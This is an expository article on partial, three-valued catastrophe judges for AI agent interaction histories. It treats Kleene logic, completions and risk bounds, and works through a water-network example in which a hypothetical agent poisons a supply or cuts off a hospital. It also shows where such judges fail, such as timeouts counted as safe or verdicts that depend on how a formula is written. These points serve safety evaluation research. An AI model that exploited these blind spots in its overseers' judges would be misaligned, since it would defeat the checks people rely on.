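# Three-valued and partial catastrophe predicates over agent interaction histories

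## What a partial catastrophe judge is

A catastrophe predicate is a function that takes the full record of an agent's interaction with its environment and returns a verdict on whether a catastrophe occurred. The agent can be any system that acts and observes in turn, such as a program that drives a car or a language model that operates software tools. AI safety researchers use these predicates to define a safe agent as one whose records seldom or never receive the verdict "catastrophe". Most formal work assumes exactly two verdicts, but in practice some records support neither, for example because the log has a gap or because nobody has settled how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A partial, or three-valued, predicate returns "unknown" on those records, which makes it harder to define when the agent is safe. The subject has no settled name, and work on it is spread across mathematical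 logic, the philosophy of vagueness, program verification and reinforcement learning.

### Histories, policies and environments

The formal setting comes from general reinforcement learning, which puts very few restrictions on the agent's world. In Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent takes an action at each time step and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Only the observation matters for judging catastrophes. A *history* is the complete record of actions and observations in one run, and a *prefix* is the record of a run that has not ended. (Leike uses "history" for both.) A *policy* π gives the probability of each possible next action after any prefix. An *environment* ν gives the probability of each possible observation after any prefix and next action.

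Policy and environment together fix how likely each history is. For a history h of n steps, multiply the probability of every action by the probability of the observation that followed it:

$$P(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ and $o_k$ are the action and observation at step k, and $h_{<k}$ is the prefix before that step. If a policy sends out a repair crew with probability 0.9, and the environment then returns "pressure restored" with probability 0.8 and the run ends, that history has probability 0.72. A different policy in the same environment gives the histories different probabilities, which lets us compare the two policies.

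The formula allows the relevant past to extend beyond the latest observation, and a judge must allow this too. For this reason, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) labels trajectories, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe. Its example is a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, which may not be apparent from any single moment of the drive.

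### The total judge

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built his 2016 model "Learning with catastrophes" around a judge of this kind. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In the model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of observations and actions, which is a history in the sense above. An oracle, which could be a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript, determines whether it is catastrophic. During training, the developers may show the oracle any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that never happened, and train the agent using its verdicts. In deployment there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript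 means failure. Christiano describes a learning algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it collects if it does not fail.

Christiano's oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people had a right to expect the agent to cope with them. The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, and this assumption would be false if the oracle judged only observations. If the environment may be any computable process, then for any sequence of observations the oracle counts as catastrophic, some possible environment produces that sequence however the agent acts, and every policy fails there. Judging the agent's decisions as well blocks this argument, but someone must then work out what the agent could have foreseen, and the aim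 narrows from avoiding all catastrophes to avoiding those for which the agent is answerable.

This oracle is a *total* judge, meaning that it returns one of two verdicts on every history. Christiano thinks a human may be an adequate oracle for weak systems, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so he wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training. This addresses the problem of wrong verdicts, but the model still doesn't let the oracle report that it cannot tell whether a history is catastrophic.

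Recent work on measuring AI agents keeps the same form. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe trajectory and 0 for any other. They search the trajectories a language-model agent could produce, whereas most tests look only at the few it happens to produce. They treat the environment's responses as fixed once the model has made its tool calls, so every ν factor in the product above equals 1 and the model alone determines the probability of a history. Their safety score is the share of the probability of all trajectories above a likelihood cutoff that falls on safe ones. Their judge is total partly by convention, since they count a malformed tool call as safe because it never reaches the environment. It is also total by selection, since they removed prompts whose outputs the safety evaluator could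 not label reliably before they drew their 72 test prompts.

With a total judge J, the *risk* of a policy is the combined probability of all the histories that J labels as catastrophes:

$$R_J(\pi) = \sum_{h\,:\,J(h)=\text{catastrophe}} P(h)$$

The policy is *ε-safe* if this sum is at most ε. The *risk threshold* ε is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a policy still counts as safe.

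Franco and Gershenson (2026) give a probabilistic definition of agent safety in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. It draws the agent's input from a distribution and requires that the chance of a dangerous request within a set number of steps stay below ε. They reject a simpler definition, under which an agent passes if dangerous requests make up no more than roughly a fraction ε of its run, because an agent that is certain to make a dangerous request can still pass if the run is long enough. Their own definition also has a weakness, which they acknowledge, because an attacker looks for an input that works instead of drawing one at random.

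The definition of ε-safety above shares this weakness. It rates a policy in one given environment, whereas Christiano wants the policy to be safe however the environment behaves. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, accordingly argues that a statistical claim about an agent must state the distribution of runs it refers to, and notes that a released collection of logs does not specify one. The length of a history matters too. If each history covers one episode, a policy with risk 0.05 per episode has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one catastrophe over ten independent episodes. Taking "not even once" seriously therefore requires letting a single history cover the whole deployment or choosing a very small ε.

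### Adding the verdict "unknown"

A *partial judge* labels each history "catastrophe", "safe" or "unknown" (written "?"). A *completion* of a partial judge is a total judge that agrees with it wherever it gives a definite verdict. A judge that leaves k histories unknown has 2ᵏ completions, since each of those histories can be labeled either catastrophe or safe. The *optimistic completion* counts every unknown history as safe, and the *pessimistic completion* counts them all as catastrophes. Every other completion lies between these two, and so does the risk it assigns to a policy. The range from the optimistic risk to the pessimistic risk is the policy's *risk interval*. Known links between the unknown histories may rule out some completions, and the completions consistent with those links are called *admissible*.

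If a policy can produce an unknown history, a partial judge alone does not determine the policy's risk, because the sum above is missing a verdict. So the definition of ε-safety must specify a completion. A policy π is ε-safe under the completion C if $R_C(\pi) \le \varepsilon$. The same policy can be ε-safe under one completion but not another.

The idea of a completion predates research on AI agents. Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook, *Introduction to Metamathematics*, treats partial functions, which have a value for some arguments and none for others, and partial predicates, whose value can be true, false or undefined. An extension of a partial function agrees with it wherever it has a value, and a completion is an extension of a judge. Kleene also notes that an algorithm can fail to yield a value either by stopping without one or by running for ever. A programmer can easily fix a judge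 that stops without a verdict by adding a default, and Kleene describes this repair with 0 as the default value. A judge that runs for ever is harder to fix, because in general no algorithm can tell that it will never reach a verdict, and so it cannot be made to print "unknown" on all the histories where it runs for ever.

### Where "unknown" comes from

The symbol "?" records that a verdict is missing but not why. The reason determines whether there is a fact about the history that the judge has failed to capture, and which completions make sense.

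Often there is such a fact, but the record lacks the evidence for it. Huang discusses a telecom agent that must never restore a phone line whose contract has ended. The log shows what the contract database returned but not whether the contract had actually ended, and the two can differ if the database is stale. More generally, Huang proves that if two runs give a checker the same observation but differ in the truth, no checker that uses only that observation is right about both. If the missing fact is the same in every run, like the position of a building, exactly one completion is true, and it makes sense to look for further evidence or ask how probable each completion is. If the fact varies between runs with identical logs, every completion is wrong about some of them, since a completion gives one verdict per log. The remedy in that case is to enlarge the history to include the hidden fact.

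A fact can also be unavailable because a computation does not finish, and then no witness or sensor can supply it. Suppose an agent installs a program on a pump and ends its run. The program searches for a number with some property and drains the reservoir if it finds one. A judge that simulates the program will discover the danger if the search succeeds, and will wait forever if it does not. Franco and Gershenson build a similar agent, which runs a harmless program and requests a dangerous one if the first ever halts. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program halts, so for a suitable choice of program no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe, or even list the safe ones. With fixed limits on context, values and running time, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete in general, so no algorithm answers it in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P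 and PSPACE are equal.

Some partial judges have no computable completion. This follows from a theorem in Kleene's textbook, which constructs two disjoint sets of numbers such that a program can list each set, but no algorithm can sort all numbers into two classes that keep the sets apart. Suppose the histories are numbered, and a judge runs both listing programs, returning "catastrophe" if a history's number appears on the first list and "safe" if it appears on the second. This judge is an ordinary program, but it has no computable completion. Its optimistic and pessimistic completions exist as mathematical functions, but no program computes them. An evaluator could set a time limit and count every timeout as safe. The resulting program would always answer, but it would be the optimistic completion of a weaker judge, and it would pass at least one history that the original judge would eventually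 have labelled a catastrophe.

When a concept is vague, there may be no fact about whether it applies to a given case. Ten homes without water for an hour is not a catastrophe and a whole city without water for a month is, but no further measurement will decide some of the cases in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls these absolute borderline cases, in which the question itself is incomplete. In a relative borderline case, the question has an answer but the means of finding it are inadequate. For example, a boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to someone who only looks at him, but not once his mother calculates his body mass index.

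Each completion of a vague judge draws the line between catastrophe and safety in a different place. None of these lines is the true one, so it is doubtful that asking how probable each completion is means anything. Each completion must still treat related cases consistently. If 4,000 homes without water is a catastrophe, then 6,000 homes without water for the same time and in the same conditions must be one too, because no way of making the concept precise would count only the smaller outage.

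Philosophers disagree about how many questions really have no determinate answer. Tracing down from the rib cage can settle where a snake's tail begins, though the question may at first seem unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler held that inquirers should never give up on a question by declaring it indeterminate. A third verdict also doesn't remove vagueness. "Safe" can shade into "unknown" as gradually as it would have shaded into "catastrophe", and a judge with three verdicts must draw two such boundaries.

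Sometimes the history has not ended. For example, an agent closes a main valve for maintenance, and the test software stops the run at its step limit before the valve reopens. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, encounter a similar problem in a theory of agents that assign a utility to every possible history. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only a finite prefix, so the prefix has more probability than all its continuations together. On one interpretation, the surplus probability is the chance that the interaction ends there, which the literature calls death, and the finite record needs its own utility. On the other, the surplus represents total ignorance of what follows and can be spread over the continuations in any way. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the surplus tends to match a real chance of death.

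The same choice arises for the closed valve. If the interaction ended there, the record is a complete history, and the judge must return a verdict on a city with its main valve shut. If only the recording stopped, the record is a prefix, and the missing fact is about the future and depends partly on what the policy does next. It then makes sense to fill the gap with a verdict only if some possible continuation would make that verdict correct, so prefixes need their own rules.

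The last source is a case outside what the judge covers. Suppose a judge of drinking-water safety receives a run in which the agent answered billing queries and published every customer's home address. "Safe" would be true of the water but misleading about the run, and "catastrophe" would rest on a standard this judge does not contain. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed open specification for reporting agent evaluations, separates such cases from the rest by classing a claim about an agent's behaviour as a pass, a fail, not applicable or unresolved. Three further states cover invalid evidence, incomplete evidence and evaluator error. The specification never treats an unknown outcome as a pass or counts an evaluator's failure against the agent.

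For a history outside a judge's remit, a second judge with the right standard is more useful than any completion of the first. Christiano's model contains a default for some of these histories, though he does not describe it as one. His oracle is defined to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the observations are plausible, so every implausible transcript counts as not catastrophic, which is an optimistic completion.

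### The water network

An agent runs a city's water network, and only four histories are possible. In h0 it carries out an ordinary repair. In h1 it poisons the supply. In h2 it cuts off the north district for a week, and in h3 it does the same to the south district. The city's only hospital is in one of these two districts. Cutting off the hospital is a catastrophe, but a week without water in the other district is a nuisance that counts as safe. The judge has no information on which district contains the hospital, so it returns "unknown" on both h2 and h3.

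Two policies are candidates for the job. They face the same environment, and the risk threshold ε is 0.05.

| History | What happens | Verdict | Probability under policy A | Probability under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | Ordinary repair | Safe | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| h1 | Supply poisoned | Catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| h2 | North district cut off for a week | ? | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| h3 | South district cut off for a week | ? | 0.03 | 0.03 |

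The two unknowns come from missing evidence about a fact that is the same in every run, so a street map would settle both.

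## How unknown verdicts combine: Kleene's logic

A judge for the water network could combine several smaller tests. One checks whether the agent poisoned the supply, another whether it cut off a district for a week, and a third whether the hospital stands in that district. The judge reports a catastrophe if the agent poisoned the supply or cut off the hospital at any step. If some tests return "unknown", the judge needs a rule for combining their results into one verdict. The logician Stephen Kleene published such a rule, now called strong Kleene logic, in 1938.

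Each test evaluates a statement, such as "the agent poisoned the supply", and returns true, false or "?". The judge as a whole evaluates the statement "a catastrophe occurred", so true means the verdict "catastrophe" and false means "safe".

### The strong tables

Strong Kleene logic gives a compound statement a definite value whenever its definite parts settle the matter:

| p | q | not p | p and q | p or q |
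|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | ? | false | ? | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| ? | true | ? | ? | true |
| ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| ? | false | ? | false | ? |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | ? | true | false | ? |
| false | false | true | false | false |

An "or" is true if either part is true, and an "and" is false if either part is false, whatever the value of the other part. "If p then q" abbreviates "not p, or q".

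There is a shorter way to remember this. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, put the values in the order false < ? < true. Then "and" is the minimum of its parts, "or" is the maximum, and "not" swaps true with false and leaves ? alone. Minimum and maximum work for any number of parts, so they also cover "at every step" and "at some step". For a history h of n steps, let $P_k$ be the statement that the agent poisoned the supply at step k, and $C_k$ the statement that it cut off the hospital at step k. The judge is then

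$$J(h) = \max_{1 \le k \le n} \max(P_k, C_k)$$

In a run of three steps, the agent makes a repair, then cuts off a district that may contain the hospital, then restores the water and poisons it. These steps have the values false, ? and true, so the maximum is true and the verdict is "catastrophe". If the third step had been another repair, the values would have been false, ? and false, and the verdict would have been "unknown".

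So one confirmed catastrophe decides the verdict, regardless of gaps in the record. Without one, a single gap makes the verdict "unknown", and longer runs are more likely to contain a gap. Suppose a harmless run has 200 steps and each step independently has a 1% chance of a missing reading. The judge returns "safe" with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and "unknown" the rest of the time. Rephrasing the judge as "every step was harmless" doesn't change the verdicts, because in this logic, as in ordinary logic, the negation of a maximum is the minimum of the negations.

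### Why Kleene chose these tables

Kleene's argument for the tables, in *Introduction to Metamathematics*, concerns statements whose truth is computed by a program that may never halt. Suppose a program evaluates "p or q" by running one program for p and another for q, and the program for p is still running. Even if p will never get a value, the main program cannot use that fact, because it can detect only that p has no value yet. If it returns "true" at this point, that answer must be right whether p turns out to be true or false.

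This means a truth table may have a definite entry where one part is ? only if the same entry appears both where that part is true and where it is false. Kleene calls such tables *regular*. Paoli and St. John (2024) explain in their *Editorial Introduction* to a journal issue on Kleene's logics that the strong tables have the most definite entries of all regular tables that agree with ordinary logic on true and false.

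Kleene offers more than one reading of the third value, and the same tables apply to all of them. It can mean "undefined", which excludes the other two values, as when a program never halts and so returns neither true nor false. It can also mean "unknown", in which case the statement may still be true or false. He also suggests reading all three values relative to a fixed state of knowledge, such as what is known after running the programs up to a given stage. The hospital's location is unknown but not undefined, and the last reading describes the knowledge of a judge with a time limit.

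### Learning more never overturns a definite verdict

The order false < ? < true ranks values by how close they are to true. A second order ranks them by how much information they carry. In this *information order*, written ⊑, the value ? lies below both true and false, and neither of those lies below the other:

$$? \sqsubseteq \text{true}, \qquad ? \sqsubseteq \text{false}$$

Every value is also ⊑ itself. When someone gets the street map of the city, the value of "the hospital is in the north" moves up this order, from ? to either true or false.

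A connective is *monotone* if moving its parts up the information order never moves the result down or sideways. For "or", this means that if p ⊑ p′ and q ⊑ q′, then (p or q) ⊑ (p′ or q′). There are three cases to check:

- If "p or q" is true, at least one part is true. That part stays true, so the compound does too.
- If "p or q" is false, both parts are false and stay false.
- If "p or q" is ?, there is nothing to prove, since ? lies below everything.

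"Not" is monotone because it sends ? to ?, and "and" is monotone because "p and q" equals "not (not p or not q)". Any compound built from monotone connectives is also monotone. Fitting, in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*, notes that monotonicity in this order is the modern way of stating Kleene's regularity.

If the strong tables give a composite judge a definite verdict, filling in its unknown tests therefore cannot change that verdict. Filling them in can only change an overall verdict of "unknown" to "catastrophe" or "safe". A theorem in *Introduction to Metamathematics* extends this beyond truth tables. If a program computes a value by calling partial functions, it computes the same value after any extension of those functions. The theorem covers any judge that gets information about its component tests only by running them, even if the judge cannot be written with "and",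 "or" and "not".

Some three-valued logics lack this property. In the one Jan Łukasiewicz published in 1920, "if p then q" is true when both parts are unknown. Suppose the rule is "if the agent shut the main valve, it warned the hospital", and the log covers neither event. Under Łukasiewicz's table, the agent has followed the rule. If a recovered log then shows that the agent shut the valve without a warning, the value changes from true to false. Kleene's table gives ? at the start, so there is no definite verdict to retract.

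The guarantee assumes that evidence is only added. If a technician finds that a pressure sensor was faulty, a test may change from false to true. That change is not a move up the information order, so the judge's verdict may flip too. Two working sensors can also contradict each other. Fitting describes Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which adds a value for a database that records both answers. This value is above true and false in the information order because it represents too much information.

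### One judge under three rules

Software often uses other truth tables. In *weak Kleene logic*, the connectives agree with ordinary logic when all parts are definite, but a single unknown part makes the whole compound unknown. "True or ?" is ?, and so is "false and ?". The Soviet logician Dmitry Bochvar arrived at the same tables in 1938, in work available in English in his *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus* (1972). He wanted to analyse the paradoxes of logic, and read the third value as "meaningless". On this reading, a sentence with a meaningless part is itself meaningless, so the third value should spread from the part to the whole.

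John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, took a third approach. In *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960), McCarthy defines the connectives by instructions that a machine carries out from left to right:

- "p and q" means: if p, then q; otherwise false.
- "p or q" means: if p, then true; otherwise q.

If p has no value, the machine never evaluates q, and the compound has no value. So "false and ?" is false, but "? and false" is ?. McCarthy considers this dependence on order desirable because the machine can skip q when p determines the answer. Programmers can also use the order to guard a test that could fail. "The log has a pressure reading, and the reading is zero" is safe to evaluate in this order, but in the reverse order the program would look up a reading that may not exist.

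The water judge shows how much depends on the choice. Let P stand for "the agent poisoned the supply", N and S for "the agent cut off the north district for a week" and the same for the south, and $H_N$ and $H_S$ for "the hospital is in the north" and "the hospital is in the south". The judge is

$$P \;\text{or}\; (N \;\text{and}\; H_N) \;\text{or}\; (S \;\text{and}\; H_S)$$

The log determines the values of P, N and S in every history, but without a map, $H_N$ and $H_S$ are both ?. The table below lists McCarthy's rule twice, with the checks in different orders. Both versions test for poison first. One then follows the formula, checking whether the agent cut off a district and then whether the hospital is there. The other looks for the hospital before checking whether the district was cut off.

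| History | Strong Kleene | McCarthy, cut-off tested first | McCarthy, hospital tested first | Weak Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0: ordinary repair | Safe | Safe | ? | ? |
| h1: supply poisoned | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | ? |
| h2: north cut off | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| h3: south cut off | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The strong Kleene tables give these histories the same verdicts as earlier. Weak Kleene logic gives no definite verdict on any of them, even the poisoning, because every history involves the missing map. Under policy A, which makes an ordinary repair with probability 0.93 and poisons the supply with probability 0.01, the strong tables give a definite verdict in 94% of runs. Under McCarthy's rule with the two tests inside each bracket swapped, only 1% of runs get a definite verdict.

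The columns don't contradict each other, though. Fitting points out that McCarthy's logic is also regular, and that every regular three-valued logic lies between Kleene's weak and strong logics. An evaluator who uses a weaker rule gets fewer definite verdicts, but no wrong ones.

Each rule corresponds to a way of running the checks. The strong tables describe checks that run in parallel, where the first decisive answer stops the rest. McCarthy's rule describes the short-circuit "and" and "or" that most programmers know from their own language. The weak tables describe a program that waits for every check to finish, as Fitting says most implementations of Pascal do. They also describe a judge that crashes if any check raises an error.

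Running checks in parallel is necessary only when ? means that a check may never finish. If the map lookup returns the value "unknown", ordinary sequential code can apply the strong tables, as the database language SQL does for comparisons with missing entries. The same judge can therefore follow different tables depending on whether a missing map produces a return value, a crash or an endless wait. *Proof Systems for Reasoning about Computation Errors* (2009) combines the logics of parallel and short-circuit evaluation into one logic for reasoning about both without distinguishing them, and its tables leave some entries open.

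The order of checks can matter even when every check runs, because one check may change what a later one reads, for example by opening a valve to measure the pressure behind it. In *Fully evaluated left-sequential logics*, Ponse and Staudt (2025) study rules under which a program evaluates every part from left to right, and the weakest of their logics allows for such side effects.

The weak tables look like a poor choice for most catastrophe judges, since a missing street map that leaves one check unknown would make the combined verdict unknown even if another check found a poisoning. They are easier to justify when ? means that the record itself is corrupt. If one check finds that somebody has overwritten part of the log, a "true" from another check on the same log may be unreliable too, so it makes sense for the combined verdict to be unknown.

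To stop the third value from spreading, Bochvar distinguishes "internal" connectives, which follow the weak tables, from "external" ones, which never return the third value. The external statement "p is valid" is true if p is true, and false if p is false or meaningless. Applied to "a catastrophe occurred", this operator turns every unknown into "safe", the optimistic completion. The external statement "p is not false" turns every unknown into "catastrophe", the pessimistic completion. Neither operator is monotone. For example, "p is valid" changes from false to true when p changes from ? to true. A verdict that rests on either default may therefore have to be withdrawn when the missing fact becomes known.

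### Judges that can confirm a catastrophe but never rule it out

Some judges can give only one of the two definite verdicts. Consider a judge that must decide whether the pump program, which drains the reservoir if its search succeeds, ever does so. The judge can check in finite time whether the program has drained the reservoir within its first y steps. Whether the program drains it at *any* step is the maximum of infinitely many such checks, one for each y. The maximum is true if one check is true and false only if every check is false, so a simulation can establish that it is true but not that it is false.

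A statement is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms it in finite time whenever it is true. If the statement is false, the program may run forever. *Introduction to Metamathematics* proves that some semi-decidable statements have negations that are not semi-decidable, so no program can reliably confirm that they are false. If a catastrophe is defined by such a statement, its judge returns either "catastrophe" or no verdict.

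In practice the evaluator stops the simulation after some number of steps t. Call the resulting judge $J_t$:

$$J_t(h) = \begin{cases} \text{catastrophe} & \text{if the simulation finds one within } t \text{ steps} \\ ? & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising t moves verdicts up the information order. Some unknowns become catastrophes, and no catastrophe is withdrawn. Counting timeouts as safe would break this guarantee, because a longer simulation could change a safe verdict to a catastrophe.

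For some judges, no computable time limit is long enough to reveal every catastrophe, even if the limit depends on the history. If evaluators could compute such a limit, they could simulate that many steps and return "safe" if no catastrophe had appeared. This would confirm safety in finite time, which the theorem rules out for these judges.

Evaluators can also run a second program that looks for proof of safety, such as a proof that the pump program's search must fail. Kleene shows that if one program confirms a statement whenever it is true and another confirms its negation whenever it is false, running both side by side decides the statement. For the judges above, no second program can prove every safe history safe, but one that does so for some histories still turns some unknowns into "safe" without risking a false verdict.

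The definition of a catastrophe also affects which verdicts the judge can reach. Negating a test that can only confirm produces one that can only refute. Suppose a catastrophe means that the program drains the reservoir and never sends a warning. If the judge can check for either event only by simulating and waiting, it can never confirm this catastrophe, because a warning may still come after the reservoir drains. Changing the definition to "drains the reservoir without a warning in the 100 steps before" fixes this, because the judge then has to check only those 100 steps for a warning.

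Semi-decidable tests also make evaluation order matter more. If short-circuit code runs the simulation first and the simulation never ends, the code never reaches the poisoning test, however clear the evidence of poison. A judge that alternates between the two tests, one step at a time, will find the poison.

### Where the strong tables fall short

Both parts of the statement "h2 is a catastrophe or h3 is a catastrophe" are unknown, so the strong tables give ?. But the statement is true, because the hospital is in one of the two districts and each history cuts off a different one. The tables also give ? for "exactly one of h2 and h3 is a catastrophe", which is true for the same reason.

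Even logical truths can be unknown in Kleene's logic. The simplest case is the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", which is unknown whenever p is. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Kleene logics* proves that no formula built from "not", "and", "or" and "if" is true under every assignment of values, in either the strong or the weak logic. If all the basic statements are ?, every step of the calculation gives ?, so the whole formula is ? too. Bruns and Godefroid make the same point about their own logic.

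This can make a judge miss a catastrophe. Add a fifth history to the water network, in which the agent cuts off both districts for the same week. The hospital has no water, wherever it is. The judge computes

$$\text{false or (true and ?) or (true and ?)} = \;?$$

and returns "unknown". The designers could add a clause by hand, "or (N and S)", and the strong tables would then give "catastrophe". Given that the hospital is in one of the two districts, ordinary logic treats the old judge and the new one as equivalent. Under Kleene's tables they differ, so the verdict depends on how the designers happened to write the judge down.

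No better truth table would help, because a table for "or" has only one entry for the case where both parts are unknown. That entry would have to be true for "the hospital is in the north, or it is in the south" and ? for "the hospital is in the north, or the reserve tank is leaking", whose parts are unrelated. Changing which values count as acceptable doesn't help much either. Paoli and St. John describe the Logic of Paradox, which keeps the strong tables but counts both true and ? as acceptable. In that logic "p or not p" is always acceptable, but so is "p and not p" when p is unknown.

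Whether the failure of excluded middle is a fault depends on what "?" stands for. Bochvar intended the failure, since "p or not p" should be meaningless if p is. The hospital's location, however, is a settled fact, and the tables ignore the link between the two unknowns, which the evaluators know about. We can fix this by evaluating the whole judge under each admissible completion and keeping any verdict that is the same under all of them, a method philosophers call supervaluation. Here there are two admissible completions, one with the hospital in the north and one with it in the south, and the fifth history counts as a catastrophe under both.

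## Risk bounds from the optimistic and pessimistic completions

Some histories stay unknown no matter how well a judge combines its tests. How much they matter depends on how often the policy produces them. Let p be the probability that a run of the policy is judged "catastrophe", and u the probability that it is judged "unknown". The remaining runs, with probability 1 − p − u, are judged "safe".

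Any completion C keeps the definite verdicts. Its catastrophes are therefore the ones the judge has already confirmed, plus whichever unknown histories C labels as catastrophes:

$$R_C(\pi) = p + \sum_{h\,:\,J(h)=?,\;C(h)=\text{catastrophe}} P(h)$$

The sum covers some, all or none of the unknown histories, so it is at least 0 and at most u. It follows that

$$p \;\le\; R_C(\pi) \;\le\; p+u$$

The optimistic completion gives a risk of exactly p and the pessimistic completion gives exactly p + u, so tightening either bound requires further information. In the water network, policy A has p = 0.01 and u = 0.06, so its risk interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07. Policy B's runs from 0.03 to 0.09.

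The completions give only some of the values in the interval. For policy A, the four completions give risks of 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.07. The risk could also be a value such as 0.02 if the missing fact varies between runs with the same log, because then, for example, a third of the h2 runs could be catastrophes. The bounds still hold, since the unknown runs add between 0 and u to the risk.

### A three-way verdict

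Comparing the interval with the risk threshold ε gives a verdict on the policy:

- safe, if p + u ≤ ε
- unsafe, if p > ε
- undetermined, if p ≤ ε < p + u

A policy is safe if it is ε-safe under every completion, unsafe if it is ε-safe under none, and undetermined otherwise. With ε = 0.05, policies A and B are both undetermined.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) uses almost the same rule for probabilistic models with unknown labels. As printed, its condition for failing a property includes p = ε, so a policy with p = ε and no unknown histories would both pass and fail. The strict inequality above avoids this.

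New evidence can only narrow the interval. Suppose it settles an unknown history of probability r. The lower bound p rises by r if the history was a catastrophe, the upper bound p + u falls by r if it was safe, and the other bound stays the same. So a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on a policy is as stable as a definite verdict from Kleene's tables, as long as the earlier evidence doesn't need correcting.

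The intervals are less useful for comparing policies. B's risk exceeds A's by 0.02 under every completion, because both policies produce h2 and h3 with the same probabilities. But the intervals overlap, so their end points alone don't show which policy is riskier. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) uses bags of marbles to make the general point that two different states of knowledge can give every event the same lower and upper probability.

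### Inner measure, belief and plausibility

Mathematicians call such bounds inner and outer measures. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013) describes a process that picks one of several blocks with known probabilities, then picks an element of that block with an unknown probability. The best lower bound on the probability of landing in a set is the total probability of the blocks wholly inside it, which is the set's *inner measure*. The best upper bound is the total probability of the blocks that overlap it, which is its *outer measure*. A partial judge sorts runs into three blocks. The set of true catastrophes contains the "catastrophe" block, misses the "safe" block and may overlap the "unknown" block, so its inner measure is p and its outer measure is at most p + u.

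Arthur Dempster arrived at the same numbers in the 1960s by another construction. In the work of Dempster, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, each outcome of a random process points to a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A history with the verdict "catastrophe" points to {catastrophe}, one with the verdict "safe" to {safe}, and an unknown one to {catastrophe, safe}. Glenn Shafer later developed this into a theory of evidence. In that theory, the *belief* in an answer is the probability that the set contains nothing else, and its *plausibility* is the probability that the set contains it at all:

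$$\text{Bel(catastrophe)} = p, \qquad \text{Pl(catastrophe)} = p+u, \qquad \text{Bel(safe)} = 1-p-u$$

The beliefs in "catastrophe" and "safe" add up to 1 − u. An ordinary probability would have to divide the missing u between them, for instance equally, which would give policy A a risk of 0.04. Halpern shows that treating an equal split as knowledge leads to unjustified confidence. Someone who assigns probability ½ to heads for a coin of unknown bias, and treats the tosses as independent, must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. An evaluator who gave each of a million unknown runs an independent 50% chance of being a catastrophe would be just as sure that about half of them were, without having learned anything about them.

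Belief and plausibility also have more than one interpretation. Fagin and Halpern treat them as the smallest and largest of the probabilities consistent with what is known. This works for the hospital, which has a definite location. Halpern notes that Shafer instead regards belief as a representation of evidence. That reading fits vague cases better, because if there is no fact about whether an outage was a catastrophe, there is no true risk for the bounds to enclose.

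The choice of theory starts to matter for conditional questions, such as what share of policy A's catastrophes are poisonings. Poisoning has probability 0.01, and catastrophes as a whole have a probability between 0.01 and 0.07, so the share is between 1/7 and 1. Fagin and Halpern's formula for conditional belief gives these bounds, whereas Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/7. Fagin and Halpern trace the difference to a hidden assumption in Dempster's rule, that the event being conditioned on occurs whenever it can. Here that event is a catastrophe, so the rule treats every unknown run as a catastrophe and implicitly uses the pessimistic completion.

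### Manski's bounds for missing data

Economists reached the risk interval by studying surveys in which some people do not answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which he introduced in 1989. It begins with the law of total probability. Applied to a judge, this gives

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{judged})\,(1-u) \;+\; P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{unknown})\,u$$

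We can learn u and the first term, p, from test runs, but not the share of unknown runs that were catastrophes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk is therefore between p and p + u. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) proves that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, since the risk reaches them when all the missing outcomes take their lowest or highest value. Its example is a study of whether homeless people have a home six months later, when the researchers can find only some of them again.

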